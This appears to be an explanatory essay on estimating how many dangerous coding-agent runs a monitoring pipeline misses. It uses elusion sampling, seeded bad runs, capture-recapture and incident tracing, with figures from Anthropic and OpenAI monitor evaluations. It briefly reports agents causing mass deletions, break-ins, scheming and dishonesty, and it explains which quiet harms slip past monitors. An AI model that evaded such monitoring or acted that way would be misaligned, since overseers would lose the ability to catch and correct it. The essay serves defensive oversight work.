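Anthropic found the break-ins because another company disclosed one, and it found the deleted jobs because someone could see they were missing. A company that wants to know what its monitoring misses before such an incident has to look for it deliberately. It can read some of the runs its pipeline passed over, plant known bad runs and count how many reach a reader, compare the pipeline's finds with those from a separate source, or trace how past incidents escaped detection.

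### Reading what the pipeline passed over

Lawyers have this problem when they search a client's files for a court case. They must hand over every responsive document, meaning every document the other side is entitled to see. In an elusion test, someone reads a random sample of the documents the search left out and counts the responsive ones. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, describes the test as adding to, or even replacing, older ways of validating a search.

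In a patent dispute over neck fans, one company had left out 590,706 documents. It sampled 2,397 of them and found two responsive ones, according to the decision on FindLaw. That suggests about 490 responsive documents among all those left out, with a 95 percent interval from about 60 to 1,780. Missing 490 would mean a recall of 99 percent if the search had found 50,000 responsive documents, but only about 50 percent if it had found 500.

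The two-stage pipeline described earlier clears about 990,000 of the example company's million runs. Suppose the company reads 3,000 of these at random and finds no dangerous ones. By the rule of three, up to one in a thousand of the cleared runs, or nearly 1,000 in total, could still be dangerous. The table shows how often the company would get this result, and what the pipeline's recall would be if it had caught 18 dangerous runs.

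| Dangerous runs missed | Recall | Chance that the 3,000 runs are all harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 99% |
| 20 | 47% | 94% |
| 200 | 8% | 55% |
| 990 | 2% | 5% |

The company therefore learns very little from a clean test. Even a monitor that never flagged anything, and so missed all 20 dangerous runs, would pass 94 percent of the time. To show that the pipeline had missed no more than four of them, the company would have to read about 446,000 cleared runs, which would cost about $107,000 with Claude Fable 5.2. ACEDS warns that sampling in lawsuits also becomes more burdensome as responsive documents get rarer.

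The test works much better on flags that the pipeline raised and then dropped. According to the law firm Sidley, the pile sampled in the fan case included documents that reviewers had rejected as well as those that matched no search term. If the company had a second stage like Anthropic's, which discards 95 percent of flags, it would drop about 9,500 runs a month. If that stage wrongly dropped a fifth of the 18 dangerous runs that the first pass had flagged, about one in 2,600 dropped runs would be dangerous, compared with one in 495,000 cleared runs. Finding no dangerous runs in a sample of 3,000 dropped runs would rule out eight or more misses in that pile, and reading all 9,500 with Fable would cost about $2,300. The pile would have included the two mass deletions of computing jobs that Anthropic's monitor flagged but that never reached a reader.

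Mistakes by reviewers can also make recall look too high. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* recommends sampling the documents that reviewers accepted, the ones they rejected, and the ones nobody reviewed. Suppose 6 of the company's 18 catches were harmless, and its reviewers had wrongly dismissed 4 dangerous runs. The first pass also missed 2, so the company would have caught 12 of 18 dangerous runs. Its true recall would be 67 percent instead of 90 percent.

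Anthropic's researchers read some training and test records by hand, including some chosen at random, which made this an informal elusion test. Anthropic reports that they did not see many important misses by the AI models that score those records. But if 30 of the records had been random and all 30 had been clean, the scorers could still have been missing something in one record out of ten.

### Planting known bad runs

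In a seeded test, staff insert runs they know to be bad into real traffic and count how many the pipeline sends to a reader. This works even when dangerous runs are rare, because the company supplies them itself. If it plants 29 and all of them reach a reader, it can be 95 percent confident that the pipeline catches more than 90 percent of runs of that kind.

Anthropic planted five runs from an internal exercise in a day's traffic, and its second stage found four of them. That gives an estimated recall of 80 percent, but the estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only five runs.

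| Planted runs surfaced | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 28% to 99% |
| 16 of 20 | 56% to 94% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 400 of 500 | 76% to 83% |

So the second stage could be keeping nearly all such runs or losing more than two-thirds of them. Anthropic calls this a simple evaluation. It tested only how well flags were filtered from the monitor that reads replies with their context, and Anthropic did not run a similar test on flags from its reply-only monitor.

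It measured the first stage separately by giving the monitors records of known bad behaviour. The reply-only monitor flagged 72 percent of the synthetic reasoning mentioned earlier. The next table shows results for the monitor with context, both without reasoning and when Anthropic let it reason before answering.

| Test records | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic runs with dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
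| The five runs from the internal exercise | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Internal runs chosen for reckless behaviour or a security risk | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |

A run has to get through both stages to reach a reader, so the two recalls multiply. The combined recall is 80 percent with the synthetic result (100 percent times 80 percent) and 57 percent with the last row (five-sevenths times four-fifths). At 57 percent, the example company would catch about 11 of its 20 dangerous runs instead of 16, before allowing for any runs that the monitors never read. Anthropic's best guess is that recall on individual records is high for most of the risks that a misaligned coding agent poses, except for deliberately poor work.

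### Do planted runs resemble real ones?

The monitor caught 100 percent of the synthetic runs but only 5 out of 7 internal ones, which is a reason to doubt that the synthetic result holds for real runs. If its recall on real dangerous runs were 95 percent, it would miss two or more out of seven only about 4 percent of the time. But seven runs are very few, and someone chose them for the test, so they may not be typical of dangerous runs.

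Planted runs can also be harder to catch than real ones. In some of the synthetic reasoning that the reply-only monitor missed, an agent considered a harmful action and then rejected it. Anthropic would like to catch these cases, but missing one is less serious than missing an agent that carries out the harmful action.

The second stage surfaced four of the five planted runs, or 80 percent, but neither of the two real mass deletions, which were accidents. It may have done well on the planted runs because they showed the kind of harm it was looking for. The 80 percent is therefore better evidence of how well it finds harms that Anthropic's staff had in mind than of how well it finds accidents. The full pipeline did surface several of the most important dangerous actions from the model's internal use, along with some dishonesty that nobody had otherwise noticed.

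A company could make more realistic seeds by changing one detail of a real, harmless run. In the payment example, it could take a run in which the agent correctly re-sent a payment that the bank had returned, and delete the notice of the return. The agent would then appear to have re-sent the payment without a reason, and the rest of the record would be authentic. To test the seeds, the company could mix them with ordinary runs and ask a model to pick out the altered ones. If the model did much better than chance without looking for harm, the monitor might be reacting to the same signs of editing.

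The seeds should also cover many kinds of harm, and the company should count the results for each kind separately. Suppose it plants 100 seeds, five for each of 20 kinds of harm, and the pipeline surfaces 80. The pipeline might have missed one seed of every kind, or it might have surfaced every seed from 16 kinds and none from the other four. The company still needs to read some runs chosen at random, because it can't plant a kind of harm that nobody has thought of.

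Seeds also take up reading time. In Anthropic's second stage, a researcher received around 30 summaries a week from the monitor with context, so four surfaced seeds would have taken more than a tenth of those places. Readers shouldn't know which runs are seeds, but someone has to keep a list so that nobody calls a customer about a theft that didn't happen. The company must also remove the seeds before it estimates how common dangerous runs are. With the 9,000 + 1,000 split, a single seed left among the sampled ordinary runs would add 950 to the month's estimated total of dangerous runs.

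### When to repeat the test

A seeded test measures the pipeline only as it was on the day of the test. In April, Anthropic wrote that it regularly updated the second stage's filters without measuring the effect on recall, so the four-out-of-five result may have been out of date within weeks. The company has since changed and extended its offline monitoring, and its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, contains newer monitoring evaluations. The April figures don't describe the current system, but they are still useful as an example of how to measure recall.

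The cheapest safeguard is to keep a library of seeds and run it through the old and new filters before every change. Reading 100 typical runs with Fable costs about $24. Using the same seeds for both versions makes a real difference much easier to detect. Suppose the old filter surfaces 80 seeds and the new one surfaces 70. If the two versions were tested on different seeds, a gap of that size could easily be chance. But if they were tested on the same seeds, and the new filter dropped ten and gained none, chance would produce a result that one-sided only about once in 500 comparisons.

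People who adjust filters will tend to adjust them until the familiar seeds pass, so the company should hold back some seeds from them and replace the library from time to time. It also needs to retest when the agents change, even if the filters don't, because a new model may write and act differently. Planting ten fresh seeds a month would give 120 results in a year if nothing changed. If the filters changed every month, each version would be tested on only ten seeds, and a perfect score on those would show only that recall is above 74 percent.

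### Comparing two sources of finds

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, letting them go and fishing again. If they mark 100 fish and a tenth of the next catch has marks, the lake probably holds about 1,000. This is capture-recapture, and a company can apply it to two channels that find dangerous runs separately, such as a monitor and customer complaints. If one finds n₁ runs, the other finds n₂, and m runs appear in both:

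estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

recall of the first channel = m / n₂

Suppose the monitor finds 18 dangerous runs, complaints reveal 6, and 5 are in both groups. The estimated total is 21.6, and the company knows about 19, so it has probably missed two or three. But the estimate depends heavily on the overlap when the numbers are this small. With an overlap of 4, it would be 27, and with 6 it would be 18, which would mean the monitor had missed nothing.

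OpenAI published such a comparison in March 2026 and said that its monitor had flagged everything employees had independently reported, along with other cases. The overlap m then equals n₂, so the formula gives the monitor a recall of 100 percent. How much to trust that estimate depends first on the number of employee reports.

| Employee reports, all flagged by the monitor | Lowest recall consistent with this, at 95% confidence |
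|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 100 | 97% |

If there were ten reports and the monitor had found 200 real cases, for example, it could have missed up to about 70 more.

These bounds hold only if the monitor is as likely to catch a run that an employee reports as one that no employee notices, which is probably not the case. Employees notice deleted files, strange commands and agents that ignore them, which are also fairly easy for a monitor to catch. Suppose that 40 of 100 bad runs are blatant and 60 are quiet, like the payment run. The monitor flags all the blatant ones and 30 percent of the quiet ones, while employees report a quarter of the blatant ones and none of the quiet ones. The monitor will have flagged all ten reported runs, so the formula will again give a recall of 100 percent, but the true figure is 58 percent. OpenAI's result is good evidence that its monitor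 catches what people notice, but weak evidence that it catches the rest, which is what a company most needs a monitor for.

Overlap between two AI monitors has the same weakness. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic looks for customers who misuse Claude. After each reply, Claude gets a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, these assessments flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. If the two monitors were independent and the classifier's flags were all correct, self-assessment would catch 78 percent of all harmful conversations. But both monitors are language models reading the same text, so many of the same cases are probably easy for both.

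Self-assessment has also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. This is stronger evidence of gaps in coverage than 78 percent agreement is of good coverage. When two channels tend to catch the same runs, capture-recapture underestimates how many both have missed, so a large overlap is only mildly reassuring. A small overlap is a serious warning, unless the channels look for different things, as a fraud check and a privacy check do, in which case it may be normal.

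Using a different model doesn't guarantee independence. *VSTRESS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied majority voting among automatic checkers. In one simulation, each of five checkers was wrong 35 percent of the time. Voting raised accuracy from 66 to 77 percent when their errors were independent, but gained almost nothing when they all made the same errors. The paper also measured how much real checkers' errors overlapped, on a scale where lower is better. The score was 0.78 for repeated calls to the same model, 0.54 for variants within one model family and 0.32 across families. The paper's other measures of association rise where this one falls, so the exact figures need some caution.

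A better second channel would use different evidence, as the nightly search for payments above $10,000 with only one signature does. If that search found ten such payments and the monitor had flagged the runs behind seven of them, the monitor's recall for that kind of harm would be about 70 percent, with an interval from 35 to 93 percent.

### Tracing how known incidents escaped

When a company learns of an incident some other way, it can trace the run through the pipeline to find where the run was missed. A better filter could have sent the two flagged mass deletions to a reader, but it could not have helped with the unmonitored agent in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. A company that counts missed incidents by stage can see which repair is worth making.

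A list of escapes normally can't give the pipeline's recall, because it leaves out the runs that the pipeline caught. Anthropic's break-ins are a partial exception, since the later scan was so broad that the four known incidents are probably most of the severe ones in those records. Routine monitoring had found none of the four, and Rep. Casar argues in a letter published by his office that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught them. Monitoring with a recall above 53 percent would have had less than a 5 percent chance of missing all four. This estimate treats the incidents as independent, although they had a similar cause. It also describes the whole arrangement, including the lack of offline monitoring for most tests, rather than the monitor's ability.

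Tracing is also biased towards harms that leave visible damage, so a company that repairs only the stages where known incidents escaped may neglect stages that miss less visible harms. Recent months will also look safer than they were. If harms take 30 days on average to be discovered, as assumed earlier for retention periods, people will have found only about 37 percent of a month's harms by the end of that month. The company should therefore compare months only after allowing the same time for discovery in each.

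An investigation can have its own gaps, like the one that made Anthropic's first search miss the January break-in. A company can check for missing runs without reading any, by comparing the number of runs in its monitoring store with the number on its bill from the model's developer. If the bill covers a million runs and the store holds 980,000, then 20,000 runs could not have been selected, and someone should find out where they took place.
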